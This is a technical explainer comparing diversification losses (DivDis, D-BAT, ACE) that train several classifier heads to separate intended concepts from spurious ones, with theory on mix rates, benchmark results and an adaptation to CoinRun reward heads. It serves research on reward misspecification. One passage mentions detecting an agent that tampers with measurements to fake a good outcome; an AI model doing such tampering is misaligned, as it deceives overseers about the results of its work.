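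where $\lambda_g$ is the weight on group $g$. Labels that come from a model's own predictions are known as pseudo-labels, and these are "hard" because each is simply 0 or 1. If the smiling face with the word SAD is among the chosen images, head 1 trains towards "happy" on it and head 2 towards "sad". Images outside the chosen sets add nothing to the penalty. Choosing the top $k$ is not a smooth operation that gradient descent can adjust, so the program alternates: it selects images, updates the network with the selection held fixed, and selects again.

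The bound starts at zero and rises in a straight line. If $\bar r$ is the final value and the rise takes $\mathcal{T}$ iterations, its value at iteration $t$ is

$$\bar r_t=\min\Big(\frac{t}{\mathcal{T}}\,\bar r,\ \bar r\Big).$$

Daniels and colleagues raise it after each pass through the training data. Early in training, when the heads don't yet reliably indicate where the concepts conflict, only the strongest candidates receive pseudo-labels.

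Hard pseudo-labels also tend to move the boundaries between classes into gaps where there are few images, because the heads have to be confident about the chosen images. Daniels and colleagues expect human concepts to have their boundaries in such gaps too, so this should favour a head that uses only the expression over one that uses a blend of expression and text. This assumption about the data may not hold for every concept.

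By default, the method divides an overall bound equally among the groups. Daniels and colleagues also use a variant that pools the groups and takes the most probable combinations of image and group. An experimenter who knows that only one kind of disagreement is possible can leave the other group out of the loss.

### The mix rate

What separates the three losses most clearly is how many disagreements they require. For two concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$, the mix rate of the unlabelled images is

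$$r=\Pr[C_1(x)\ne C_2(x)]=r_{01}+r_{10},$$

where $r_{01}$ is the share with $C_1=0$ and $C_2=1$, and $r_{10}$ the share with the labels reversed. With more than two concepts, $r$ counts every image on which any two of them differ. The terminology varies between papers. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* uses the "spurious ratio", which for two concepts is $1-r$, and Lee and colleagues' "mix ratio" describes the labelled data instead.

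Suppose training succeeds, so that one head reproduces $C_1$ and the other $C_2$, both with complete certainty. This correct pair has zero loss on the labelled images. None of the penalties can go below zero, and other pairs of heads can reach zero. The correct pair therefore minimizes the total loss only if its penalty is zero.

For DivDis, this requires the concepts to be independent on the unlabelled images. Let $a$ be the share of images with $C_1=1$ and $b$ the share with $C_2=1$. Independence means that $r_{10}=a(1-b)$ and $r_{01}=(1-a)b$, so the mix rate has to be

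$$r^*=a(1-b)+(1-a)b.$$

Conversely, if the mix rate equals $r^*$, the two concepts are independent. The mix rate always equals $a+b-2\Pr[C_1=C_2=1]$, so it equals $r^*$ only when the probability that both concepts are 1 is $ab$, which is enough to make two yes-or-no concepts independent. The value of $r^*$ is 0.5 when each concept is present in half of the images and 0.18 when each is present in only 10%.

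Daniels and colleagues' proof covers only the mutual-information term. The regulariser also requires both concepts to have the expected label frequencies $q$ in the unlabelled data. If one concept is much more common there than the other, they can't both match $q$.

D-BAT's penalty is zero only if the models disagree on every unlabelled image, so the correct pair reaches the minimum only at $r=1$. At any lower mix rate, both models are certain of the same label on some images, and each such image adds an infinite penalty, $-\log 0$.

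ACE's condition is that $\bar r_g\le r_g$ for every group. If it holds, at least $k_g$ images really belong to each group $g$. The correct pair ranks these images above the others and already predicts the pseudo-labels they receive, so the penalty is zero. If the bound is so high that $k_g$ exceeds the number of real members, the selection must include an image that doesn't belong, and the loss penalises the correct pair.

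The inequality has to hold for each disagreement group separately. In CelebA-CC, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour and gender coincide on the labelled images, 49% of the unlabelled images fall into one disagreement group and 1% into the other. An overall bound of 0.1 is well below the total mix rate of 0.5, but dividing it equally gives a bound of 5% for each group, five times the smaller group's actual share. The pooled variant avoids this problem by taking most or all of its images from the larger group.

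The proof also treats the unlabelled images as one fixed set, but the program selects images within each batch. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 unlabelled images for their image and text data. With a bound of 0.05 per group, the program picks three images per group from each batch. If the true rate is exactly 0.05, about 37% of random batches will contain fewer than three members of a given group, and some images in those batches will get false pseudo-labels. It therefore makes sense to set the bound somewhat below the best estimate of the true rate.

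*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* uses points on a square to show how DivDis and D-BAT behave away from the mix rates that suit them. The correct label depends on whether a point is left or right of centre. All the labelled points are in the upper left or lower right, so "above or below centre" fits them equally well, and the first model has learned that rule. At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT's second model finds the correct left-right rule, while a sequential version of DivDis finds a diagonal boundary that mixes the left-right and above-below rules. At a mix rate of 0.5, the sequential DivDis finds the correct rule, but D-BAT, if the weight on disagreement is large enough, learns the exact reverse of the first model's rule and so gets every labelled point wrong.

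This helps to settle a dispute between the two methods. Mutual information is the right measure of diversity in Lee and colleagues' version of the test, where the unlabelled points cover the whole square. *Agree to Disagree* uses the same square to argue that it is "theoretically the wrong measure", because minimising it gives the diagonal boundary. But in that test all the unlabelled points were in the two quarters where the rules conflict, a mix rate of 1.

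### One hundred unlabelled images

Take 100 unlabelled images and two balanced concepts that conflict on 10 of them, five in each direction. The correct pair then predicts $(0,0)$ on 45 images, $(1,1)$ on 45, $(0,1)$ on 5 and $(1,0)$ on 5. Each head predicts each label half the time, so independence would put 25 images in each cell. The mutual information is

$$2(0.45)\log\frac{0.45}{0.25}+2(0.05)\log\frac{0.05}{0.25}\approx 0.529-0.161=0.368\ \text{nats}.$$

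DivDis penalises the correct pair of heads by this amount, multiplied by the penalty's weight. For the penalty to be zero with both labels balanced, the heads would have to disagree on 50 images, and at least 40 of those disagreements would be wrong.

D-BAT penalises all 90 agreements. Real models never assign a label a probability of exactly 1, so the penalty is finite in practice. If both models give a probability of 0.99 to the labels they predict, the penalty is about 3.9 for each agreement and about 0.02 for each disagreement.

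With an overall bound of 0.1, ACE selects five images for each of the two groups. These are the ten images on which the concepts conflict, and the loss is zero. With a bound of 0.5, it selects 25 for each group, although each has only five real members. The other 40 selections are false disagreements, likely on images that one of the heads is least sure about.

The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of heads. It assumes that every head is certain, fits all the labelled data and predicts each label for half of the unlabelled images. The ACE columns count selections whose pseudo-labels contradict the heads' predictions.

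| Pair of heads | Disagreements | DivDis: mutual information | D-BAT: agreements penalised | ACE, bound 0.1: false selections | ACE, bound 0.5: false selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head per concept (correct) | 10 | 0.37 | 90 | 0 | 40 |
| Both heads on the same concept | 0 | 0.69 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Disagree on ten arbitrary images | 10 | 0.37 | 90 | 0 | 40 |
| Independent predictions | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
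| Exact opposites | 100 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ACE with a bound of 0.1 is the only loss here that gives the correct pair a perfect score, but it also gives a perfect score to every other pair in the table except two copies of one concept.

### Why permitting the right answer is not enough

Ordinary training also permits the correct pair, which has zero loss on the labelled images, but two copies of the proxy have zero loss too. Daniels and colleagues use this example to explain why their condition is necessary but not sufficient. Even a perfect search for the lowest loss could end at a pair far from the correct one.

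In the row for ten arbitrary images, suppose head 1 has learned its concept perfectly. Head 2 can disagree with it on any five of the 50 images that head 1 labels 0 and any five of the 50 that it labels 1, which gives about 4.5 trillion possible sets of predictions. They all have the same loss under all three methods, but only one matches the second concept.

More heads would not guarantee success either. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* proves that, for $n$ unlabelled images with two possible labels, there can be $2n-1$ sets of predictions that are each at most 50% accurate, even though any two sets agree on at most half the images. With 100 images, 199 heads could disagree this much and all do no better than random guessing. The proof does not show that training would produce such heads.

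The right answer is likely because networks learn some functions more easily than others. A rule like "read the word" is much easier to learn than an arbitrary list of ten exceptions. The simplicity bias that causes the original problem therefore also helps solve it. Once the penalty stops the second head from using the simplest rule, the bias should lead it to the next simplest.

The next simplest rule may not be a concept anyone had in mind. If the unlabelled photographs were all slightly darker than the labelled ones, a head could read the expression correctly in bright pictures and reverse its answer in dark ones. It would fit every label and disagree with an expression-reading head on every unlabelled picture without learning anything about the text. *Agree to Disagree* acknowledges that D-BAT fails when it is easier to tell the two data sets apart than to learn another feature, and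 that larger networks find such shortcuts more easily. Daniels and colleagues similarly warn that ACE's heads may learn to disagree based on unrelated features.

ACE is also sensitive to how the heads are initialized. The loss strengthens whichever disagreements rank highest, so early mistakes can reinforce themselves if those disagreements come from blurred images rather than real conflicts between concepts. The rising bound limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

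### Comparing gradients instead of predictions

A method by Teney and colleagues needs no unlabelled data, so it has no mix rate to get wrong. It compares what the heads respond to on the labelled images. As *Agree to Disagree* presents it, the penalty for two heads is

$$\delta(x)=\nabla_h g_1(x)\cdot\nabla_h g_2(x),$$

where $h$ is the network's internal representation of image $x$, and $g_i$ is head $i$'s score for the class it considers most likely. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i$ gives the direction in which a small change to $h$ would raise that score fastest. If the product of the two gradients is zero, the directions are at right angles. A head that uses only the half of an image containing a digit and a head that uses only the half containing a vehicle would meet this condition.

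Unfortunately, two heads that read the same digit from different pixels would also have gradients at right angles, even though they use the same information. There are many ways for this to happen, which may be why Teney and colleagues trained as many as 96 heads in some experiments. The method also starts from a fixed representation, so none of the heads can recover the harder feature if the network that produced the representation discarded it.

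## How the losses perform on images and text

Experiments on images and text mostly confirm that different losses work best at different mix rates. They also show that the choice of network, which the proofs do not cover, can matter as much as the choice of loss.

### DivDis's first results

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on existing benchmarks after removing the labelled examples that broke each benchmark's spurious correlation. In their Waterbirds-CC (CC stands for "complete correlation"), every labelled land bird is on land and every labelled water bird is on water, while the unlabelled photographs include all four combinations of bird and background. They scored each model by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the combination it classifies worst. A classifier that used only the background would score 0%, because it would misclassify every land bird on water.

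They normally trained two heads. To choose one, they looked up the true labels of the 16 unlabelled images on which the heads' predictions differed most, and kept the head that was right more often. The chosen head's worst-group accuracy was 82.4%. An ensemble of two independently trained networks reached only 34.8%, and using labels to choose between its members raised this to just 36.0%. The labels probably helped so little because neither network had learned to rely on the bird.

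On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis with 4 labels from the new data did better than two other methods with 128 labels. One of these methods added the labeled images to ordinary training, and the other used them to retrain a network's last layer. On pictures that join a handwritten digit to a vehicle, DivDis needed only one label to find the better head. It classified the vehicles with over 75% accuracy, while methods designed for incomplete correlations did no better than random guessing.

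DivDis also did well on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting tumours. It used 455,954 labelled images and 600,030 unlabelled ones from a different hospital. Its accuracy on new hospitals was 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled data. Nobody built two known concepts into these images, so the result does not show what each head learned. On the ordinary version of CelebA, where the labelled photographs include some exceptions, DivDis's worst-group accuracy was only 55.0%. A method that gives more weight to difficult examples reached 81.1% when tuned for worst-group accuracy, but 40.6% when tuned for average accuracy.

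### How often the concepts conflict

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, none of whom wrote the DivDis or D-BAT papers, used the published code to test both methods in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They assumed someone always picks the best head, so their results show whether a good head exists, but not how easy it is to find.

Their first test used the joined digits and vehicles, with the vehicle as the intended concept. They varied the mix rate of the unlabelled pictures from 0 to 1, then tested the models on pictures in which digit and vehicle were unrelated. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1 and DivDis at 0.5, as the theory predicts. At other mix rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and neither tuning the weight on disagreement nor adding more models made up for the drop.

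They repeated the test on CelebA-CC, with hair colour as the intended concept and gender as the other. For a fair comparison, they used the sequential version of DivDis. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Mix rate of the unlabelled photographs | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6 ± 0.3 | 84.8 ± 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 ± 0.2 | 86.1 ± 0.1 |
| 0 | 74.6 ± 0.6 | 73.2 ± 0.4 |

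Each method again does best at its predicted mix rate, but its accuracy at the other nonzero rate is less than 2 points lower. D-BAT has no lead over DivDis even at a mix rate of 1. Having some conflicts matters much more, since both methods are 8 to 13 points worse at a mix rate of 0. Average accuracy can hide bad results on rare combinations such as blond men, so worst-group accuracy might have shown a larger difference between the losses.

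Daniels and colleagues compared DivDis, D-BAT and ACE on six data sets. One contains points on a grid, two contain joined pictures, and two are Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. The sixth contains pairs of sentences to be classified by whether they contradict each other. In the labelled data, a negation word such as "never" appears in every contradictory pair and in no others. The team trained two heads on each data set at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with three random seeds per setting. They ran ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. To test whether each head had learned a different concept, they used accuracy averaged over both concepts, relative to ordinary training, as their main score.

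With a bound of 0.1, ACE did better than the other methods at a mix rate of 0.1, but lost accuracy as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it led at mix rates of 0.5 and above and did badly below that. DivDis was at its best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. These results agree with the theory and show that a bound can be too cautious. A bound of 0.1 is still valid at a mix rate of 1, but ACE then uses only a small part of the available evidence.

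This test is independent for DivDis and D-BAT but not for ACE, because Armstrong and Gorman of Aligned AI were on the team and the company partly funded the work. The paper describes ACE as "patent pending". Benoit and colleagues did not test ACE.

D-BAT may have scored higher with more training. Daniels and colleagues trained their image models for five passes through the data and split these between D-BAT's two models, with half the usual batch size for each. Benoit and colleagues, who considered the number of passes an important setting for D-BAT, tried 30 and 100. The two teams used different optimisers, so these numbers are not directly comparable. Daniels and colleagues attribute the low scores to data sets where both concepts are about equally easy to learn, so that the first model blends them. Another of their experiments supports this explanation: on ordinary Waterbirds, giving one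 model background labels instead of bird labels raised D-BAT's average accuracy on birds from 60.2% to 89.6%.

Averaging over data sets also hides that DivDis's ideal mix rate depends on how common each label is. In CelebA-CC, changing the mix rate also changes the balance of hair colours and genders. The two concepts would be independent at a mix rate of 0.59 with the label balance of the 0.5 condition, and at 0.75 with that of the 0.75 condition. DivDis's independence assumption therefore holds almost exactly at 0.75, but not at 0.5.

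ACE can either divide the bound equally among the disagreement groups or pool the groups. Dividing it worked better on the three balanced data sets, and pooling on the three unbalanced ones. Daniels and colleagues used the better option for each data set in their main comparison, but someone with no labels for the new data might not know which to choose.

### Architecture and pretraining

All three methods rely on a network's preference for some rules over others. This preference depends on the network's architecture and any earlier training. To measure the effect, Benoit and colleagues ran DivDis and D-BAT with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, using three seeds for each. Eight of the combinations included pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with or without its labels.

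The image experiments used Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home, a set of pictures of 65 kinds of household and office objects. In Office-Home, the labelled images were product pictures and clip art, and the test images were ordinary photographs. The table shows four of the ten combinations. The Waterbirds-CC columns give worst-group accuracy in percent, and the Office-Home columns give average accuracy. ResNet50 is a standard image network, and ViT, a vision transformer, is a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

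| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC: ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet with labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT, ImageNet with labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |
| ViT, ImageNet without labels (Dino) | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
| ResNet50, no pretraining | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |

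On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis and D-BAT both more than doubled the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained ResNet50. With a vision transformer pretrained on the same labelled photographs, DivDis did worse than ordinary training. The vision transformer was the best network for Office-Home, where switching to it from ResNet50 raised D-BAT's accuracy by 21 points. Using D-BAT instead of ordinary training raised accuracy by only about 3 points. DivDis's better head was less accurate than ordinary training in all four Office-Home comparisons. A network's accuracy on ImageNet also did not reliably predict how well it would work with these methods. The network with the highest ImageNet accuracy did poorly with both on Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home.

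DivDis scored 70.5% on Waterbirds-CC, well below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported with the same kind of network. This is not a failed replication, because Benoit and colleagues used a different version of the Waterbirds images and turned off data augmentation (the random cropping and flipping that DivDis applies to training images by default) to give both methods the same conditions.

The researchers also checked whether the heads were learning real rules or disagreeing at random. They trained two new networks on a head's predictions and measured how often the two agreed on unseen images. If the head follows a rule that this kind of network learns easily, the two should agree often. The test used photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with the kinds divided into two classes of five. In the labelled photographs, this division always matched another labelling that networks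 learn easily.

Agreement was 0.82 for D-BAT's heads and 0.81 for DivDis's, close to the 0.83 for the intended classes and well above the 0.63 for random labels. But the heads were only 60.1% and 57.3% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks' inductive biases kept the heads from disagreeing arbitrarily but led them to unintended rules. In a similar experiment on Waterbirds, pretraining raised DivDis's worst-group accuracy from 28.9% to 81.3% and D-BAT's from 25.3% to 59.1%. Agreement was high with and without pretraining, so it cannot be used to tell whether a head has learned the intended concept.

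The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues showed this for D-BAT with two architectures, a ResNet18 and a simpler fully connected network, using the same ten kinds of photographs. For each architecture, they found an unintended labelling that it tended to learn over the intended one, and they chose labelled photographs on which all three labellings agreed. They then made two sets of unlabelled photographs, in each of which the intended labels always contradicted one architecture's unintended labelling and were unrelated to the other's.

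When the unlabelled photographs contradicted the rule that the fully connected network tends to learn, that network reached 89.2% accuracy and ResNet18 reached 56.7%. ResNet18 did better, with 77.0% against 55.4%, when the photographs contradicted the rule that it tends to learn. This follows from D-BAT's loss, which leads the second model to the right answer only if the first model's rule is always wrong on the unlabelled data. The example is artificial, and Benoit and colleagues did not try it with DivDis, but it shows that an architecture that works well with one set of unlabelled data may fail with another, even when the labelled examples are the same.

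### More than two heads

Extra heads should help when the data contain more than two concepts. Lee and colleagues tested this on collages of a handwritten digit, a house number, a garment and a photograph, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best head for each part of the collage. The last row shows how well a network can do on each part.

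| | Digit | House number | Garment | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

Four heads did better than two on every part, but they did not learn one concept each. The best accuracy on the photographs was barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so none of the four heads would have been useful to a designer whose intended concept was the photograph.

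Benoit and colleagues tested whether extra heads could make up for a poor choice of network. They took the second-best network for each method and data set and increased the number of heads from two to five. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis's worst-group accuracy was 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. The second model D-BAT trained there was still its best, at 57.1%, and the next three each reached about 45%. On Office-Home, D-BAT gained less than a percentage point and DivDis lost almost three.

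DivDis's best head on Waterbirds-CC performed worse with many more heads, up to 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect an optimisation problem, because the loss averages the penalty over all pairs of heads, and training seemed to reduce that penalty poorly with more than about eight heads. Combining the pairs differently might work better, so their results don't rule out using many hypotheses. But adding heads to the existing method is not a substitute for a suitable network.

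### When the labels include a few exceptions

In practice, a correlation that looks complete may have unnoticed exceptions. Daniels and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on ordinary Waterbirds, where 240 of the 4,795 labelled photographs show a bird against the "wrong" background. They trained all heads on the bird labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the spread between runs.

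| Method | Birds, average | Background, average | Birds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

ACE with a bound of 0.5 had the highest worst-group accuracy, but its 3.2-point lead over DivDis is smaller than DivDis's spread of 8.1. Daniels and colleagues call ACE's result "substantially higher" in one place and "comparable" in another, and "comparable" fits the spreads better. With a bound of 0.1, ACE was not clearly better than ordinary training.

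The difference between ACE and DivDis is much clearer in background accuracy. ACE's other head classified the background correctly 90.7% of the time, although it was trained without background labels, while the best DivDis head was correct 72.9% of the time. Someone who only wanted a bird classifier would gain little from this. It matters more when the designer does not know which concept the simpler head will learn, because then both heads need to be accurate.

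DivDis's 67.7% is also lower than the 81.0% that Lee and colleagues reported for ordinary Waterbirds. Unlike Daniels and colleagues, Lee and colleagues used labels from the new data to tune their settings.

### Tuning without labels for the new data

Every method here has settings to tune, but tuning them by accuracy on the new data requires labels that the user is not supposed to have. Lee and colleagues suggest using accuracy on held-out labelled data instead, because in their Waterbirds experiments it rose and fell with worst-group accuracy on the new data. Daniels and colleagues object that this should fail when the spurious feature and the label are perfectly correlated in the labelled data. For DivDis, they found no correlation between the loss on held-out labelled data and the error on new data.

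The two findings are compatible. Lee and colleagues ran their check on ordinary Waterbirds, which includes labelled images where the background doesn't match the bird. A classifier that used only the background would get those images wrong, so held-out accuracy partly indicates which concept a head has learned.

Daniels and colleagues instead use the total loss on held-out data, which includes the disagreement penalty on unlabelled examples. For ACE, this loss correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on the new data. For DivDis and D-BAT, it predicted accuracy well only when the mix rate suited the loss. Using it to tune all three methods therefore favours ACE somewhat. Daniels and colleagues partly acknowledge this by calling it less principled for the other two.

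They also use this loss to choose ACE's bound. ACE averages its penalty over the examples it selects, so the loss should stay about the same as the bound rises and get worse only once the bound passes the true mix rate. The user can therefore train ACE with many bounds and keep the highest one before the loss gets worse.

To test this, they varied both the total bound and the bound for the smallest group, and fitted a smooth surface to the resulting losses. The signal was very strong for the joined pictures and moderate for Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. It is hard to decide how much deterioration is too much. They kept the highest bound whose loss was within the best 20%, but called this threshold ad hoc because they had picked it knowing the true mix rates and the test accuracies. They have not shown that the threshold works on other data sets, and the method requires many training runs.

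### Heads that disagree for the wrong reason

Daniels and colleagues name two fundamental limits of ACE. One is the sensitivity to the bound, and the other is that heads can fit all the labels while disagreeing based on unrelated features. A low validation loss does not rule this out, since heads that disagree consistently about something irrelevant can also produce one.

Gradient descent cannot optimize a count of disagreements directly, because the count changes in jumps, so disagreement losses use a smooth substitute. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) studied methods that train one model to disagree with another on new data while still fitting the labelled data. They proved that two existing substitutes can reach their lowest value without achieving the best trade-off between fit and disagreement. D-BAT's loss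 was not one of the two, but they note that there is no proof that minimizing it achieves the best trade-off.

Marchant and colleagues propose a substitute that has such a proof, and in almost 80% of the cases they tested, it produced a larger gap between disagreement on new data and on labelled data. They developed it to estimate a model's error and to detect harmful changes in data, where the aim is to find the most disagreement. Finding separate concepts is different, because the correct heads agree on most examples when the mix rate is low.

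In an early application to language models, Daniels and colleagues used ACE to detect whether an agent had tampered with measurements to fake a good outcome. ACE did better than DivDis but worse than a method that looks for signs of tampering. They suggest reducing disagreement over irrelevant features by penalising differences between a network's internal representations of labelled and unlabelled data. The penalty would have to be selective, because only the unlabelled data contains the mixed examples that distinguish the concepts.

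## Turning classifier heads into reward heads

A CoinRun reward head is a classifier, so the losses developed for image heads apply with little change. The data are very different, however. Photographs can be collected and their labels balanced before training starts, whereas an agent has to generate game frames by moving around, and almost none of those frames contain a reward.

To turn classifier heads into reward heads, an experimenter labels moments from the training levels, chooses the heads' inputs, collects unlabelled frames from new levels, and trains the heads.

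### Labelling rewarded moments

An agent plays the labelled levels while the experimenter records each transition $(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ and its reward. The label $y_t$ is 1 if the transition earned the reward and 0 if it did not. Let $x_t$ be the part of the transition that the heads receive. The reward that head $i$ computes is then

$$\hat R_i(x_t)=p_i(1\mid x_t).$$

The loss on the labels is the same as for images, and the game supplies the labels, so no one has to label the data by hand. The conversion is simple in CoinRun because the reward is always 0 or 1. A game with many reward sizes would need heads that predict a number, and the disagreement losses would also have to change because they compare discrete labels.

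The labels are very unbalanced. If an agent needs 100 steps to reach the coin, the episode contains one rewarded moment and 99 unrewarded ones. A head that always predicts "unrewarded" is 99% accurate but useless. Better metrics are the share of rewarded moments that a head detects and the share of its reward predictions that are correct.

Frames from the same episode also resemble each other far more than separate photographs do. A standard formula for clustered samples shows how much this can matter. If $n$ frames come in groups of $m$, and some feature has a correlation of $\rho$ between frames in the same group, they estimate the feature's average about as precisely as

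$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. With 50 frames from each of 50 levels and a correlation of 0.5, 2,500 frames are worth about 98. For the same reason, an experimenter should hold out whole levels for validation. Holding out random frames would put near-copies of the training frames in the validation set.

The choice of unrewarded frames also matters. If they all came from the first half of a level, a head could fit the labels by detecting whether the end wall is on the screen. Adding frames from the last few steps before the coin rules this out, because they show the wall but are unrewarded. A head could still fit the labels by detecting whether the agent has reached the wall.

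Many game environments restart as soon as an episode ends, so the image returned with the reward may already show the next level. Heads trained on that image would learn to recognize the start of a level rather than the state that earned the reward.

### What the heads receive

A single frame shows where things are, but not how they are moving. Two or more stacked frames also show movement, and can show that a coin has just disappeared. Adding the action lets a head represent a reward that depends on what the agent did. Armstrong and colleagues used two frames in their CoinRun experiment, with a bar across the top that encoded the action.

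A photograph classifier involves a similar choice of input, but extra input can mislead in more ways in a game. For example, if the agent always moved right when it touched the coin in the labelled levels, "moving right while touching something" also fits the labels. A head could then use the action to disagree with another head in the new levels without learning either intended concept.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measured how much irrelevant inputs harm reward learning. The reward models were trained on comparisons between pairs of recorded movements. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target, and the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the size of the action. The model also received joint angles and velocities. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of these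 extra features, and removing them all improved it drastically. But a designer can do this only by knowing which features are irrelevant.

The wall proxy gives reward only the first time the agent reaches the wall. To represent it, a head also needs a record of earlier visits, which two frames don't contain. A head that recognises "at the wall" would therefore give reward again at every step the agent stays there.

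### The explorer decides the mix rate

In image classification, the mix rate describes a fixed set of pictures. In a game it also depends on the policy that collects the frames. Let $d^\pi$ be the distribution of moments that an exploration policy $\pi$ encounters in the unlabelled levels. Then

$$r(\pi)=\Pr_{x\sim d^\pi}\big[C_1(x)\ne C_2(x)\big],$$

where $C_1$ might be "touches the coin" and $C_2$ "reaches the wall". A level with a displaced coin contributes nothing if the agent dies in the first pit. An agent that presses random buttons will rarely get to either the coin or the wall. An agent already trained in the labelled levels will often reach the wall and take some coins on the way, but it will seldom touch a coin on a ledge.

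Gaps in the data can even create a proxy. In another of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a simulated robot feeds a person with a spoon, and in most recordings the spoon approaches the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions instead of a shorter distance. The two match until the spoon passes the mouth. The model ranked 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but the robot trained on it moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. That robot succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. Recordings with the spoon behind the head would have distinguished the two rewards.

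*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses a glass of water in a similar way. An agent carries the glass through a grid to a goal and can observe the ripples. If it always walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water reliably predicts success. Calm water can be distinguished from success only if the agent sometimes stops elsewhere. The paper includes a version with random obstacles, partly because these might halt the agent away from the goal.

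In general, the labels do little to constrain the learned reward in states the labelled data doesn't cover. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no guarantee is possible when a reward function learned in one environment is used in another with very different reachable states. What it rewards there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

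### A worked example

In an illustrative example, an agent explores 50 unlabelled levels for 50 steps each, which yields 2,500 frames. The agent collects a coin located away from the wall in 15 frames and never reaches the wall. The two goals therefore conflict in 15 of the 2,500 frames, a mix rate of 0.6%.

Suppose both heads learn to detect the coin. They make identical predictions, which is exactly what DivDis should penalise, but their mutual information is only

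$$-0.006\log 0.006-0.994\log 0.994\approx 0.037\ \text{nats}.$$

With balanced labels, the penalty would be 0.69. Two identical heads that predict reward on no more than 15 frames can incur a penalty of at most 0.037 here, because the penalty shrinks as they predict reward less often.

DivDis's main penalty is zero for any pair that includes a constant head. The wall head is constant here because it predicts "unrewarded" all 2,500 times. The penalty is therefore zero both for two wall heads and for the correct pair, one coin head and one wall head, so it doesn't favor the correct pair over two copies of the proxy.

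The table compares three pairs of heads, again under the assumption that every head is certain. The ACE values are for the pooled variant, with selection from all 2,500 frames at once.

| Pair of heads | DivDis: mutual information | D-BAT: agreements penalised | ACE, bound 0.1: false selections | ACE, bound 0.006: false selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin, one wall (correct) | 0 | 2,485 | 235 | 0 |
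| Both wall | 0 | 2,500 | 250 | 15 |
| Both coin | 0.037 | 2,500 | 250 | 15 |

D-BAT penalises the correct pair almost as heavily as the others, because both heads rightly predict no reward on 2,485 frames. ACE with a bound of 0.1 forces disagreement on 250 frames, when only 15 real conflicts exist. A bound of 0.006 matches that number. ACE also handles rare conflicts better than D-BAT in one respect, because it averages its penalty over the frames it selects. Two identical heads therefore receive the same penalty for missing 15 conflicts as they would for missing 1,500.

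Unfortunately, the training program usually works on batches. A random batch of 64 frames contains 0.4 useful frames on average, and about 68% of batches contain none. With a bound of 0.006, the pooled variant rounds up and selects one frame per batch, so it selects a false one whenever the batch has no conflict. The variant that divides the bound between groups rounds down and selects nothing, so the penalty disappears.

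Because the wall frames are missing, a head for "reaches the wall", a head for "touches a coin at the wall" and a head that never predicts reward in the new levels all make the same predictions on these 2,500 frames. All three could fit the labelled data, and no loss that depends only on these predictions can distinguish them, however well it handles rare events.

### Making conflicts less rare, and the cost

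Letting the agent explore for longer would help with the missing wall frames. Suppose it spends 200 steps in each level, takes the same 15 coins and reaches the wall in 30 levels, with one frame for each arrival. The number of conflicts triples to 45, but there are 10,000 frames, so the mix rate falls to 0.45%. The DivDis penalty would be about 0.02 nats for two wall heads and practically zero for the correct pair, so training would now favor the correct pair, though only weakly.

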